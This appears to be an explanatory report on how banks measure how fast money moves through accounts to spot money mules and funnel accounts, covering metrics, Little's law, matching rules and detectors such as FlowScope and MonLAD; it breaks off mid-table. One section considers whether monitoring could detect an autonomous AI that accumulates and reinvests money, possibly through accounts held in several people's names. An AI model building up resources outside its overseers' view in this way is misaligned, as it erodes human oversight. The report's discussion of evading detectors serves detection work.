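# Turnover, pass-through and dwell time as signs of automated money movement

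## Money mules, funnel accounts and how banks watch account flows

Money laundering is the process of hiding where criminal money came from so that criminals can spend it. Ahmad and Deodhar (2026), in *Money-Mule Detection as a Relational Learning Problem*, cite a United Nations estimate that money equal to two to five percent of world output is laundered each year, and that authorities seize or freeze less than one percent of this money. Much of it travels through ordinary bank accounts, so banks watch their customers' accounts, including how fast money moves through them. Three measures describe this speed. Turnover is how many times over an account pays out its average balance, the pass-through ratio is how much of the incoming money goes out again, and dwell time is how long money stays in the account.

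### Mules and funnel accounts

A money mule is a person or account that receives criminal proceeds and passes them on for someone else. The most recent official US definition is in the *Joint Statement on Suspicious Activity Report Confidentiality Considerations Regarding Communications with Customers* (2026), and it includes mules who don't know what they are doing. The statement was issued by four bank regulators and the Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN), the Treasury bureau that collects banks' reports of suspicious activity. According to the Justice Department's *Money Mule Initiative*, some people become mules by answering online job advertisements with vague duties that amount to receiving and sending money. Others believe they have won a sweepstake or found a partner online. A mule may wire the money onward, convert it to gift cards or cryptocurrency, or give someone else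 access to the account.

Suppose a caller claiming to work in a bank's fraud department persuades a retired teacher to send $9,000 to a "safe" account at 10:00. The account belongs to a student who has taken a job as a payments assistant. On her employer's instructions, she keeps $450 and forwards $8,550 to an account at a second bank at 10:40. The owner of that account sold his login details some weeks ago, and at 11:15 a stranger uses them to spend all $8,550 on cryptocurrency. When the teacher grows suspicious that evening and calls his bank, the student's account holds $450 and the other account is empty. The student's bank can see that $9,000 arrived from someone she had never dealt with and that 95 percent of it left within forty minutes, but not the phone call or what happened at the second bank.

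According to the Treasury Department's *2026 National Money Laundering Risk Assessment* (2026), mules help criminals by standing between the crime and the money's final destination, which obscures the trail. Real chains can be longer than two accounts. In Help Net Security's *Money mule networks evolve into hierarchical, business-like criminal enterprises*, Michal Tresner, chief executive of the fraud-detection firm ThreatMark, describes second and third layers of accounts in other countries and says it takes minutes to move stolen money out of a bank's reach. His firm sells software to counter this, and he offers no data for that timing. Ahmad and Deodhar report that India's registry of suspects has sent banks the details of more than two million first-layer mule accounts.

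A funnel account does a similar job for cash. FinCEN's *Update on U.S. Currency Restrictions in Mexico* (2014) defines it as an account that receives many cash deposits in one area, often in amounts below the bank's reporting threshold, and that someone empties in a different area soon afterwards. In the typical drug-money case, an accomplice opens an account at a bank with branches in several states. Various people deposit the proceeds of local sales, keeping each deposit under $10,000. An intermediary then wires the total to a company that sells goods, and the goods are sold abroad, which gives the gang local currency with a plausible history. Sometimes the money from several funnel accounts is combined in a single account before it is sent on.

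Speed is part of the definition of a funnel account but not of a money mule. Someone is a mule because of where the money came from and whom they moved it for. A bank cannot see either in its ledger, so when it looks for mules by speed, it is using speed as a proxy.

### From payment to report

Transaction monitoring is a bank's automated search of its customers' transactions for activity that staff should review. The process is easy to follow in the United States, which publishes the manual its bank examiners use. The relevant chapter is *Assessing Compliance with BSA Regulatory Requirements*, from the Federal Financial Institutions Examination Council (FFIEC), through which federal regulators agree on how to examine banks. The BSA is the Bank Secrecy Act, the main American law against money laundering.

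Banks start the search with rules or a model. A rule is a fixed condition the bank chooses, such as more than a certain number of payments to new payees within a certain number of days. A model combines many characteristics of a customer into a score, often after training on past cases. Some systems compare customers with their own history or with similar customers. *Detection, Attribution, Narration* (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), written from inside OCBC, a bank in Singapore, describes how narrow rules miss careful mules and broad rules produce more alerts than staff can handle.

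The system produces an alert when a customer meets the condition or scores above the cut-off. The same staff also receive alerts from tellers who notice something odd and from police inquiries. An alert is only a reason to review the activity, since the sale of a house, an inheritance or a gift can set one off. For this reason, the FFIEC explains, the legal deadline for reporting runs from when a reviewer concludes that the activity is suspicious, not from the alert.

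An analyst then reviews the account's history, reads what the bank knows about the customer's work or business, searches the press, and perhaps asks the customer what a payment was for. If an innocent explanation fits the facts, the analyst closes the case. If not, the analyst passes the findings to an official or committee that decides whether to file a report.

A US bank must file a suspicious activity report with FinCEN on transactions that add up to $5,000 or more if it has reason to suspect laundering, or if the activity does not fit the customer and the bank can find no reasonable explanation for it. The bank has 30 days to file, or 60 if it cannot identify a suspect. It does not have to establish that a crime took place, because that is the job of the police. Regulators reduced the paperwork in FinCEN's *Frequently Asked Questions Regarding Suspicious Activity Reporting Requirements*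 (2025), which states that a bank need not record why it decided against a report or separately review a customer after filing one. This probably saves a good deal of time, but it also means that a bank may keep a thinner record of the people it cleared, which an outsider would need to count false alarms.

After filing a report, the bank decides by its own criteria whether to delay payments, restrict the account or end the relationship, though the police sometimes ask it in writing to leave an account open. FinCEN and the regulators have now made clear that the bank may tell the customer that it restricted the account because of suspected fraud. It may not reveal that a report exists.

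In the example of the teacher, all but $450 of his $9,000 had left both accounts after 75 minutes, before the bank's 30-day reporting period had begun. A report cannot bring that money back, but it can help the police trace the people behind the accounts, and restricting the accounts can stop the next victim's money from taking the same route. To keep the money from leaving, a bank has to run its check before it releases the outgoing payment.

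### Why analysts' time limits everything

At OCBC, a model scores between 20,000 and 30,000 cases a week, and the analysts can investigate about 100 of them. The team has three full-time members, so if each spends forty hours a week on investigations, a case gets a little over an hour. A person reviews every flagged customer before the bank acts, so faster computers would not remove this limit.

Zhang and colleagues therefore chose the cut-off score that best balanced catching mules with sparing innocent customers, while keeping the queue short enough for their analysts to get through. In tests on four weeks of cases from December 2025, about one mule in five scored below it. They accept missing these mules because a lower cut-off would bring in more cases than three people can read properly. The true share may be larger, since the tests used cases that analysts had reviewed and so left out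 mules nobody had examined.

Accounts flagged by any new warning sign have to fit within those hundred places. If thousands of shopkeepers show the same sign as mules, shopkeepers will fill most of the places. US examiners expect banks to employ enough staff for their risks and volume. FinCEN proposed a rule in April 2026 that, according to Mondaq's *Modernizing BSA/AML Compliance*, would let banks devote more of their effort to higher risks and less to lower ones. The rule would change how analysts divide their time but would not add analyst hours.

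### Precision, recall, false alarms and the base rate

Four metrics measure how well a detector uses analysts' time, and an example shows how they differ. Ahmad and Deodhar trained a model on Indian retail-banking records released by the Reserve Bank Innovation Hub, then tested it on 14,110 accounts not used in training, 373 of which belonged to confirmed mules.

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
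|---|---|---|---|
| Mule accounts | 337 | 36 | 373 |
| Other accounts | 68 | 13,669 | 13,737 |
| Total | 405 | 13,705 | 14,110 |

- Precision is the share of alerts that are right: 337 of 405, or 83.2 percent.
- Recall is the share of targets that the detector finds: 337 of 373, or 90.3 percent.
- The false-alarm rate is the share of innocent accounts that the detector flags: 68 of 13,737, or 0.50 percent.
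- The base rate is the share of all accounts that are of the kind the bank is looking for: 373 of 14,110, or 2.6 percent.

Overall accuracy is not on the list because a program that cleared every account would be right 97.4 percent of the time here without finding any of the accounts it was meant to detect.

A low false-alarm rate gives high precision only when targets are fairly common. The 2.6 percent in the table is the share of mules in a set of labeled accounts, and there is no evidence that it matches the share among all of a bank's customers. Ahmad and Deodhar mention earlier work on a Norwegian bank's data in which the share was well under one percent. If the same detector, with the same recall and false-alarm rate, were applied to 100,000 accounts of which 100 belonged to mules, it would find 90 of the mule accounts and also flag about 495 of the 99,900 innocent ones. Its precision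 would fall from 83 percent to about 15 percent.

A false-alarm rate of half a percent on the cases OCBC scores each week would produce 100 to 150 alerts about innocent customers, which alone would fill the analysts' week. The two banking systems differ, so this estimate shows the rough scale and is not a forecast.

The labels may also be incomplete. Investigators had confirmed the 373 mules, and everyone else counted as innocent, including any mules the investigators had missed. Some of the 68 false alarms may therefore have been real mules. Ahmad and Deodhar acknowledge that they cannot tell from their data, and the same uncertainty applies to any precision figure based on past investigations.

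### An AI that earns and reinvests

An accumulating AI is an AI system that earns money, keeps control of it and reinvests it without a person directing each step. It might sell a service online, spend the proceeds on computing power or securities, and reinvest the returns in the same way.

Money buys computing power, services and other people's labour, so an automated system that builds up money also builds up the means to act. Its developers, regulators or the public may want to know about it before the sums are large, and payment data is one place to look. The software could run on any rented server, where outsiders are unlikely to notice it. To buy things through the ordinary financial system, however, it needs an account, presumably in the name of a person or company, and banks already watch accounts. Money that it reinvests at once would also arrive and leave quickly, which monitoring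 for mules already measures. None of this implies wrongdoing, since the account's owner may have set the system up openly and be happy with the results.

However, a lot of legitimate software moves money in much the same way. A treasury sweep automatically empties or tops up an account, usually daily, to collect a firm's or an investor's cash in one place. A trading bot places trades by rule or model without a person approving each one. A robo-adviser automatically invests a customer's savings, then buys and sells to restore the mix of assets the customer chose.

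It is unclear whether the speed of its transfers would make an AI that is accumulating money stand out to a bank from other automated accounts. People who work with speed as a warning sign disagree about what it shows. Some think fast pass-through reveals an illicit account, because few honest customers have any reason to empty an account as soon as it fills. Others think fast movement is ordinary, since sweeps, bots and robo-advisers move lawful money just as quickly every working day. A third group thinks speed means little until the bank compares it with the customer's expected business, so money that stays for an hour may be routine at a payroll company and alarming in a student's account.

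## How turnover, pass-through ratio and dwell time are calculated

All three measures use the same bank record, which lists the time and amount of each payment into and out of an account. They summarize it in different ways, so money can appear to move through an account quickly by one measure and slowly by another.

### The formulas

Each calculation starts with a window, the period over which the bank adds up payments. For that window, the bank needs the total paid in, the total paid out and the average balance.

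- Turnover is the money paid out divided by the average balance.
- The pass-through ratio is the money paid out divided by the money paid in.
- Dwell time is the time at which a dollar leaves minus the time at which it arrived. The mean dwell time is the average over many dollars.

The average balance has to reflect how long each balance lasted. Suppose an account holds $10,000 for one hour and $1,100 for the other 167 hours of a week. Multiplying each balance by its hours gives 10,000 + 183,700 = 193,700 dollar-hours (one dollar-hour is one dollar held for one hour). Dividing by the 168 hours in the week gives an average balance of $1,153. A bank that recorded only end-of-day balances would calculate an average of $1,100 because it would miss the hour at $10,000.

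Turnover is an old banking statistic, which the Federal Reserve published for American checking deposits for many years. Calculating turnover and the pass-through ratio requires only totals. Dwell time is harder to calculate because bank records do not identify which dollars in an account went out in a particular payment.

### Little's law

A theorem about queues gives a way around that difficulty. In 1961, the American operations researcher John Little published a proof that the average number of things in a system equals the rate at which they arrive multiplied by the average time each one stays. *Little's Law as Viewed on Its 50th Anniversary* (Little, 2011) uses the example of a supermarket. If 50 customers arrive every hour and each stays for half an hour, the store has 25 customers on average.

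The proof uses a graph of the number of customers in the store from opening to closing. The area under the line is the total number of customer-hours. Dividing it by the number of hours the store was open gives the average number of customers inside, and dividing it by the number of customers who came gives their average stay. The result is exact if the store is empty at opening and closing, even if customers arrive in bursts, and regardless of the order in which they leave.

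Dollars in an account can take the place of customers in a store. The area under the graph of the balance is then the total number of dollar-hours. If the account is empty at the start and end of the window, every dollar that came in also went out, and:

average balance × window = money paid out × mean dwell time

Rearranging this gives the link between the measures:

mean dwell time = window ÷ turnover

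Suppose a household receives a $4,000 salary on the first day of a 30-day month and spends it evenly until nothing is left. Its average balance is $2,000, so turnover is 2 and the mean stay is 30 days divided by 2, or 15 days. Counting directly gives the same answer, since the first dollar leaves almost at once, the last leaves after 30 days, and the rest leave evenly in between.

The rule can still hold closely for an account that is never empty, if money flows through it steadily and the window is long compared with the time money typically stays in the account. The balances at the start and end of the window then make little difference to the total.

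### When the balance is growing or shrinking

Turnover no longer gives the correct length of stay when money builds up in the account. Suppose someone opens an account, receives $200 a day and spends $100 a day for 30 days. The balance climbs from zero to $3,000 and averages $1,500. The account has paid out $3,000, so its turnover is 2 and the implied stay is 15 days, the same as for the household.

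The dollars that left this account had stayed at most seven and a half days on average, half the implied 15. The average is that long only if the oldest money leaves first. In that case, the dollars spent on day 20 arrived on day 10, and the length of stay rises from zero at the start of the month to 15 days at the end. The rest of the implied 15 days comes from the $3,000 still in the account, which raises the average balance.

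This error can be large in real payment data. Mattsson, Luedtke and Takes (2022), in *Inverse estimation of the transfer velocity of money*, studied about 400,000 payments by some 40,000 users of Sarafu, a digital community currency in Kenya, between January 2020 and June 2021. Dividing the total paid by the average balance of the whole system gave 0.31 transactions per week for each unit of currency, which implies that a unit stayed in an account for a little over three weeks. They then traced units from account to account and found that the money people spent had been in their accounts for only 1.4 weeks on average, a rate of 0.70 per week. The difference means that about 56 percent of the currency was effectively not circulating.

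Much of the idle money was discovered only when the operator removed it. In October 2020 the organization running Sarafu reclaimed 27 percent of all the currency in two days, mainly from inactive accounts. Those units had been in the same account for 25 weeks on average, and nine in ten had never changed hands. Removing them lowered the average balance and so raised measured turnover, though Mattsson and colleagues found no discernible change in how people in Nairobi were spending.

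Old money coming back into use causes the opposite error. That October, people in the rural district of Kinango Kwale spent so much long-held Sarafu that the true average stay was about a quarter longer than turnover would imply. The same thing happens at a bank when a customer spends ten years of savings in a week. Turnover for that week makes the money look fast-moving because it leaves out the years the customer held it.

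### One deposit and three matching rules

The implied stay can hide how quickly a large payment passes through an account with a small balance. For example, an account holds $1,000. At the start of the week $9,000 arrives, and an hour later the owner sends $8,900 to someone else. The balance is $10,000 for that hour and $1,100 for the rest of the week, so the average is the $1,153 calculated above. Turnover is 8,900 ÷ 1,153, or 7.7. Dividing the 168 hours of the week by 7.7 gives an implied stay of about 22 hours, although the owner sent the $8,900 one hour after the $9,000 arrived.

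To check that figure against what happened, the bank must decide which dollars left the account. It can assume that the oldest money goes out first (first-in-first-out), that the newest goes first (last-in-first-out), or that each payment draws proportionally on all the money in the account (proportional matching). The last column of the table is calculated as if the original $1,000 had arrived 30 days before the deposit.

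| Rule | Sent from the old $1,000 | Sent from the new $9,000 | What remains | Mean stay of the money sent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-in-first-out | $1,000 | $7,900 | $1,100 new | 82 hours |
| Last-in-first-out | $0 | $8,900 | $1,000 old, $100 new | 1 hour |
| Proportional | $890 | $8,010 | $110 old, $990 new | 73 hours |

Under every rule, at least 88 percent of the money sent had been in the account for one hour. The 22-hour figure comes from dividing the week's 193,700 dollar-hours by the $8,900 that left. That money accounts for only 8,900 of the dollar-hours. The other 184,800 come from the $1,100 that stayed in the account all week.

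Little proved a second version of his law for windows that begin or end with something in the system. It counts everything that was ever present during the window, here $10,000, and gives an average of 19.4 hours spent inside the window. This average is correct whichever dollars left first, but no dollar actually stayed 19.4 hours, since 8,900 stayed one hour and 1,100 stayed all 168.

The mean stay in the table depends heavily on the rule, because a few very old dollars outweigh thousands of new ones. The median, which is the stay of the middle dollar, is one hour in all three rows. Mattsson (2019), in *Networks of monetary flow at native resolution*, found a similar gap between the median and the mean in ten months of records from an East African mobile-money provider with more than five million users. When people deposited cash and used it to pay a bill, half of the deposits were spent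 within about 16 minutes, but the mean stay was 27 hours. A bank looking for money that leaves quickly would do better to use the median, or the share of money that leaves within a fixed time, than the mean.

### Choosing a rule

Mattsson used last-in-first-out because it follows what people seem to intend. Someone who deposits $100 and promptly pays a $100 bill has used the deposit to pay the bill, whether the account already held $10 or $10,000. Proportional matching treats every dollar as interchangeable, as economists do, but its result depends on the opening balance, which the analyst must know or guess. Some detection methods don't need the opening balance. *MonLAD* (Sun, Feng and colleagues, 2022), for example, keeps a running total of inflows minus outflows, which can fall below zero.

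The choice of matching rule also affects how easily a mule could hide. Suppose the account had held $20,000 before the $9,000 arrived. First-in-first-out would count the whole $8,900 payment as old money, so the account would appear to move money slowly. Proportional matching would attribute about $2,760 of the payment to the new deposit. Last-in-first-out would still match the whole payment to the deposit that arrived an hour earlier, but it would also match a salary to rent paid the same afternoon.

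Courts face a similar question when a thief mixes stolen money with his own and the victim wants it back. In England, *Clayton's Case* established first-in-first-out for running accounts in 1816. Many American courts assume that the holder spends his own money first, so the victim can claim no more than the lowest balance since the stolen money arrived. If the $9,000 in the example had been stolen, the victim could claim $1,100 under either rule, compared with $990 under proportional matching and $100 under last-in-first-out. Courts use these rules to decide who owns the remaining money, so a rule that is fair to victims may not be the best one for measuring how quickly money moves through an account.

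On some blockchains, dwell time can be measured without assuming which coins left. Campajola, D'Errico and Tessone (2022), in *MicroVelocity*, studied four cryptocurrencies, including Litecoin and Dogecoin, in which every payment identifies the earlier receipt it spends. The time between the two is on the public record, so they could measure how long the money stayed.

### Why the pass-through ratio needs a time limit

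The household that spent its $4,000 salary over a month paid out everything it received, so its pass-through ratio is 1.0. A mule who receives $4,000 and forwards all of it within the hour has the same ratio. The household's turnover for the month is 2, with a mean stay of 15 days, while the mule's is 720, with a mean stay of one hour.

The reason is simple bookkeeping. Whatever comes into an account either goes out again or raises the balance, so:

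pass-through ratio = 1 − (increase in balance ÷ money paid in)

In the $9,000 example the balance rose by $100, so the ratio is 1 − 100/9,000, or 0.989. Over a long window, the change in balance is usually small relative to total inflows, so the ratio approaches 1.0 for anyone who doesn't save in that account. Inflows and outflows also tend to be correlated in ordinary use. Mattsson, Cellerini and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling financial transactions via random walks on temporal networks*, found this correlation in data from a closed digital-currency community and reproduced it with a model in which users differ in how readily they spend.

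The bank can fix this by calculating the share of incoming money that leaves within a time limit, such as 24 hours after it arrives. The household's figure is about 3 percent, because it spends a thirtieth of its salary on the first day. In the $9,000 example, the share is 99 percent under last-in-first-out and 88 percent under first-in-first-out, even with a limit of a little over an hour. This ratio measures the share of incoming money with a dwell time shorter than the limit, so it needs a matching rule, as dwell time does.

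Published systems often calculate the ratio over a time window instead. OCBC's mule model includes the ratio of credits to debits, the inverse of the pass-through ratio, over windows of 7, 30, 90 and 180 days, by value and by number of transactions. A seven-day window gives the same value whether the $9,000 left after an hour or after six days. The ratio is also undefined for an account that has only received money, because its debits are zero, and Zhang and colleagues record it as missing.

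Nahimana and Gaba (2026), in *Detecting Money Laundering in Rwandan Mobile Money*, use a formula that avoids the missing values. They divide inflow minus outflow by inflow plus outflow, adding a tiny constant to the divisor so that it is never zero. The result is 1 for an account that only receives money, −1 for one that only sends it, and 0 when inflow and outflow are equal. They use it as a rough sign of mule behaviour, but it has the same weakness as the ratio because it is close to zero for both the $9,000 account and the household.

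### Different meanings of "velocity"

Writers on money laundering use "velocity" for several quantities. Economists use it to mean turnover, which is how often a unit of money changes hands in a given time. Nahimana and Gaba calculate it as the total amount an account moves in a window divided by the length of the window, in dollars per hour. Fraud teams often use it to mean the number of payments per hour.

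Three invented accounts show how much these measures can conflict. The first is the $9,000 account. The second belongs to a manufacturer that receives and pays out $1 million a week in 20 payments and keeps an average balance of $5 million. The third belongs to a student who spends $120 a week in 60 card payments and keeps an average balance of $600.

| Account | Turnover per week | Amount moved per hour | Payments per week |
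|---|---|---|---|
| $9,000 received and sent on | 7.7 | $107 | 2 |
| Manufacturer | 0.2 | $11,905 | 20 |
| Student | 0.2 | $0.71 | 60 |

Each account is the fastest by one of the three measures. Amount per hour mostly reflects the account's size, and payment count mostly reflects the holder's habits. Only turnover compares what goes out with what the account holds, but it can be very high for an account that is nearly always empty, even if little money passes through. A bank using turnover therefore also needs a minimum amount, so that analysts don't spend time on an account that received $5 and sent it on.

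OCBC's model uses a further version, a "velocity ratio" that compares the last seven days of activity with a 180-day baseline. The ratio measures acceleration, so it is high for an account that becomes active after months of inactivity but unremarkable for one that has forwarded money every day for years.

Nahimana and Gaba also measure how regular the payments are. They subtract the average gap between payments from the standard deviation of the gaps (a measure of how much they vary), then divide by the sum of the two. Payments at nearly identical intervals give a value near −1, and clusters of payments separated by long gaps give a value closer to 1. Two accounts can have the same value even if money stays an hour in one and a month in the other.

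Campajola and colleagues applied the economists' definition to individual holders. If a unit of money stays with a holder for a time τ, it changes hands at a rate of 1/τ. They averaged this rate over all the money a holder has, then multiplied by the holder's share of all the money in the system to get that holder's contribution to the velocity of the whole currency. As a check, they compared the sum of the contributions each week with the total paid divided by the total supply, and the two agreed closely.

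Averaging turnover rates gives a different dwell time from averaging the stays themselves. Suppose $60 of an account's balance turns over every day and the other $40 turns over every 40 days. The average rate, weighted by balance, is 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 1/40, or 0.61 a day, which matches the $61 the account pays out each day from its balance of $100 and corresponds to a stay of 1.6 days. Averaging the stays with the same weights gives 0.6 × 1 + 0.4 × 40, or 16.6 days. The average stay is therefore 1.6 days for the dollars paid out and 16.6 days for the dollars in the account at any moment.

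A bank would also have to leave out the multiplication by the holder's share of the money, because that weighting makes large holders appear to move money quickly. Someone who holds a tenth of a currency and spends it slowly can contribute more to its total velocity than a small holder who empties an account every hour.

### What the length of the window changes

In the $9,000 example, nothing happens after the first hour. The measures still change as the bank looks over a longer period:

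| Window | Average balance | Turnover | Implied mean stay | Amount moved per hour | Pass-through ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 day | $1,471 | 6.1 | 4 hours | $746 | 0.989 |
| 1 week | $1,153 | 7.7 | 22 hours | $107 | 0.989 |
| 30 days | $1,112 | 8.0 | 90 hours | $25 | 0.989 |

The implied stay grows more than twentyfold because each extra day in the window adds another day of the idle $1,100. The amount per hour falls by a factor of 30 because the average includes more quiet hours. Comparisons between two accounts, or between two published thresholds, are therefore valid only if both use the same window.

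The pass-through ratio also depends on where the window starts and ends. If one week ends half an hour after the $9,000 arrives, that week has an inflow and no outflow, so its ratio is zero. The next week has an outflow and no inflow, so its ratio is undefined. Rolling windows, which move forward with each transaction, reduce this problem. Nahimana and Gaba use rolling windows of an hour, a day and a week, and count only transactions before the one they are scoring, to keep later data out of the model. When the $8,900 is about to leave, the rolling totals therefore include the $9,000 inflow but not the pending payment. To catch the first fast payment, the bank has to add the pending amount to the calculation.

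The full dwell time is unknown for money still in the account when the record ends. Campajola and colleagues note this gap in their own measurements and leave it open because closing it would require arbitrary assumptions. Averaging only the finished stays makes money appear to move through an account faster than it does, and the error is largest for accounts used for saving. A bank can limit this error by reporting unfinished stays separately, as lasting "at least" a given number of days.

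Even with a sensible window, one week's figure may be a fluke. *Statistical Analysis with Little's Law* recommends attaching a margin of error to an average stay estimated from the average stock and the rate of flow. One way to estimate that margin is to split a long record into consecutive blocks, calculate the figure for each block and see how much the results differ. This would suit a shop with steady daily takings, but not a new account with a single large transfer, which has no series of blocks to compare.

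### Transfers between accounts with the same owner

The calculations so far treat each account separately. Many people and most companies have more than one account and move money between them. These own-account transfers change where the money is held but not who owns it.

Suppose a shopkeeper has a checking account and a savings account, both empty. A customer pays $9,000 into checking. The shopkeeper moves it all to savings an hour later and uses it to pay a supplier 30 days after the customer's payment. Viewed alone, money moves through the checking account as fast as through a mule's account, with a dwell time of one hour and a turnover of 720 for the 30 days. The checking account's pass-through ratio for the first week is 1.0.

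The consolidated view treats the two accounts as one and removes the transfer between them. The money then stays for 30 days, turnover for the month is 1.0, and the pass-through ratio for the first week is zero. Adding up the two accounts without removing the transfer would be another mistake, because it would count the $9,000 four times, as a receipt, a transfer out, a transfer in and a payment, and bring total activity to $36,000 instead of $18,000.

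A bank can consolidate only the accounts it can see. If the shopkeeper's savings are at another bank, her first bank sees $9,000 leave after an hour. The name on the receiving account may help identify it as hers, but a company and its only shareholder are separate owners in law. If one accumulating AI controlled accounts in the names of several people, payments between those accounts would count as payments to others, because the definition depends on who owns the accounts, not who gives the instructions.

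Campajola and colleagues had to solve this problem without names. A blockchain user can have any number of addresses, and when someone spends part of a receipt, the software usually returns the change to one of their own addresses. Campajola and colleagues removed these payments to oneself and counted the time the money spent with its owner before and after each one as a single holding period. They grouped addresses using typical patterns, such as several addresses funding one payment. When their methods disagreed about which output was change, they linked none of the outputs.

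If the analyst fails to link two accounts held by the same person, moving savings between them looks like rapid spending. If the analyst wrongly links two people's accounts, real payments between them are left out of the calculation, and money that moved on within the hour appears not to have moved.

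## The case that fast pass-through gives an account away

One view is that money staying only briefly in an account usually means crime. American investigators reached a version of this view by following drug cash through banks, and computer scientists have built detectors based on it.

### The official warning signs

FinCEN made an early version of this case in *Information on Narcotics and Bulk Currency Corridors* (2011), an advisory to banks. It describes funnel accounts whose users withdraw the money "with little turn-around time", sometimes thousands of miles from where it was deposited. FinCEN thought gangs did this to save the time and expense of carrying cash across the country. FinCEN (2012) reported growing reliance on the method.

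US Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE), which investigates smuggling, lists twelve warning signs in *The Cornerstone Report* (2014). One is a short dwell time, with deposits "immediately (or within 1 to 2 days) withdrawn or wired from the account". Another is high turnover, with a high total of deposits alongside a low balance. ICE's analysis of banks' reports also found that withdrawals from funnel accounts are often similar in amount to the deposits, so the pass-through ratio is close to 1. Most of the other warning signs concern who deposits the money, where they do it, and whether the activity suits the customer's occupation.

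In one of ICE's cases, a bank employee in Phoenix let a gang use his account for a fee. Strangers deposited cash on the East Coast, and he withdrew it in Arizona. The gang, which sent marijuana through the mail, moved more than $700,000 through numerous accounts. The account holders delivered the cash by hand and kept $300 per transaction. Middlebury (2014), a page on the American college's website, describes another group that deposited over $3.3 million and withdrew almost $3.1 million, a pass-through ratio of about 0.94. These cases fit the pattern, but ICE does not give the time between deposits and withdrawals in either of its two cases, so they are better evidence that the accounts were emptied than that they were emptied quickly.

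Banks took up the warning quickly. According to CU Times' *Funnel Accounts Draw Suspicion* (2015), FinCEN counted almost 10,000 mentions of funnel accounts in one category of suspicious activity reports in 2014, compared with 123 in 2012 and 2013. FinCEN attributed the increase to its May 2014 advisory. Bank staff had therefore learned to recognize and name the pattern, but the figures don't measure how many of the accounts belonged to launderers.

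FinCEN never claimed that speed was enough to give an account away, and none of the six warning signs it listed in 2014 concerns how long the money stays. They include cash deposits far from where the account holder lives or trades, payments unrelated to the stated business, and checks signed in different handwriting from the rest of the check. The bureau warned that some of these signs can be legitimate, and that no single activity clearly indicates trade-based laundering, which disguises criminal money as payment for goods. Banks were to weigh the signs together with what they expected of the customer.

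In an August advisory, FinCEN (2025) again pointed to speed, attributing the importance of Chinese laundering networks to Mexican cartels partly to the "speed and effectiveness" of the networks' operations. A cartel hands dollars to the network in the United States, and almost at once a partner in Mexico pays the same value in pesos, minus a small fee, into the cartel's Mexican accounts. The network then sells the dollars to Chinese citizens trying to get around their country's limits on moving money abroad, often after passing the cash through mules' accounts.

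The cartel gets its pesos within moments, but the dollars can stay in a mule's account for longer because the two payments are separate. FinCEN's warning signs for these mules don't specify how quickly the money moves. A typical sign is a student or retiree who regularly receives large sums with no plausible source, then sends them to unrelated people.

### Why a launderer would hurry

The investigators describe what gangs did. The usual reason to expect launderers in general to move money as quickly is that a bank can freeze money that stays in an account. Li, Liu and colleagues (2020) built the *FlowScope* detector on the assumption that launderers leave as little as possible in the accounts between source and destination. Sun and colleagues made the same assumption for MonLAD and added that launderers control only a limited number of accounts, so they reuse each one to keep costs down.

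Suppose there is a 1 percent chance each hour that the bank freezes a mule's account. A launderer who keeps $9,000 there for an hour loses $90 on average. Over a day the average loss is about $1,930, because the chance of a freeze within 24 hours is about 21 percent. Waiting brings no benefit to offset this loss unless a slower transfer is less likely to attract the bank's attention.

The risk of a freeze probably explains fast transfers better for fraud than for drug cash. A fraud victim may call his bank the same evening, as the teacher did, so stolen money becomes risky to hold within hours. Drug cash has no such victim to alert a bank. ICE attributes the appeal of funnel accounts mainly to convenience, because cash deposited in one state is available at once in another and the gang avoids police searches on highways and at airports.

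Li and colleagues turned the argument into a score. For each middle account, they take the smaller of total inflow and total outflow, the most that can have passed through, and subtract a penalty for every dollar of difference between the two. If the penalty is 4, an account that receives $100,000 and sends on $98,000 scores 98,000 − 4 × 2,000, or 90,000. If it sends on only $60,000, it scores 60,000 − 4 × 40,000, or −100,000. The program searches for the group of linked accounts with the highest score per account. In one example from a real bank, a single account received and sent on about 452.1 million yuan and kept almost nothing.

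A launderer can lower the score by leaving money behind. Li and colleagues prove a ceiling on how much a group can launder per account without being caught, and the ceiling rises with the share the group leaves behind. With a charge of 4, leaving behind a tenth of the amount passed on raises the ceiling by two-thirds, other things being equal, but exposes that tenth to a freeze. This trade-off is the strongest part of the case, because even a launderer who knows how the detector works has to put money at risk to avoid it. However, the score uses only totals, so it is the same whether the money moved on after an hour or a month.

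The Ethereum blockchain provides a partial test of the freezing argument, because no bank can freeze ether, its currency, in an account that a thief controls directly. Launderers emptied their accounts there too. *Does Money Laundering on Ethereum Have Traditional Traits?* (2023) reports that 88.4 percent of laundering accounts held less than 1 ether, and that laundering accounts were more likely than normal accounts to hold almost nothing.

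Launderers do not always move money quickly. *Towards Understanding Crypto Money Laundering in Web3* (2023) found that many laundering accounts had very short lives, but that some careful thieves waited, including one who stole from Coinrail in 2018 and did not move the money until 2020. *How Attackers Launder Funds through Mixers* (2026) likewise found that illicit funds often moved slowly to and from mixers, which pool many users' coins to hide where they came from. These findings roughly fit the argument that thieves hurry to avoid a freeze, since those who face less risk of one can wait. A detector that looks only for fast transfers will miss the slow ones.

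### MonLAD: counting how often an account empties

MonLAD takes the order of payments into account. It reads each payment as it happens and updates a few numbers for the accounts involved, so a bank could in principle run it on live transactions. For each account it works as follows:

1. It adds payments in and subtracts payments out, starting from zero when the record begins. Sun and colleagues call this running total the residual.
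2. When the residual rises more than a set amount above its last low point, the account enters a waiting state. The program counts the payment that crossed the line and every later payment in.
3. When a payment out brings the residual back close to the low point, after a large enough fall from its peak, the account has reached a balanced state. In plain terms, it has emptied. The current residual becomes the new low point.
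4. Each emptying adds one to a count called B. The payments in that the program counted before that emptying are added to a second count, F.

The program needs no matching rule because it never has to decide which dollars left. "Close to the low point" means within a tolerance, so an account with a small leftover balance still counts as empty. Without that tolerance, a mule could avoid detection by leaving a few dollars behind each time.

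The table traces an invented account. The waiting state starts only after the residual rises by more than $1,000, and ends only after the residual falls by more than $1,000 from its peak. The tolerance is $200.

| Time | Payment | Residual | State | Payments counted since last emptying | B | F |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10:00 | +$4,000 | $4,000 | Waiting | 1 | 0 | 0 |
| 10:05 | −$3,900 | $100 | Balanced | 0 | 1 | 1 |
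| 10:20 | +$600 | $700 | Balanced | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| 10:25 | +$2,500 | $3,200 | Waiting | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10:32 | +$3,000 | $6,200 | Waiting | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10:36 | −$2,000 | $4,200 | Waiting | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| 10:41 | +$2,800 | $7,000 | Waiting | 3 | 1 | 1 |
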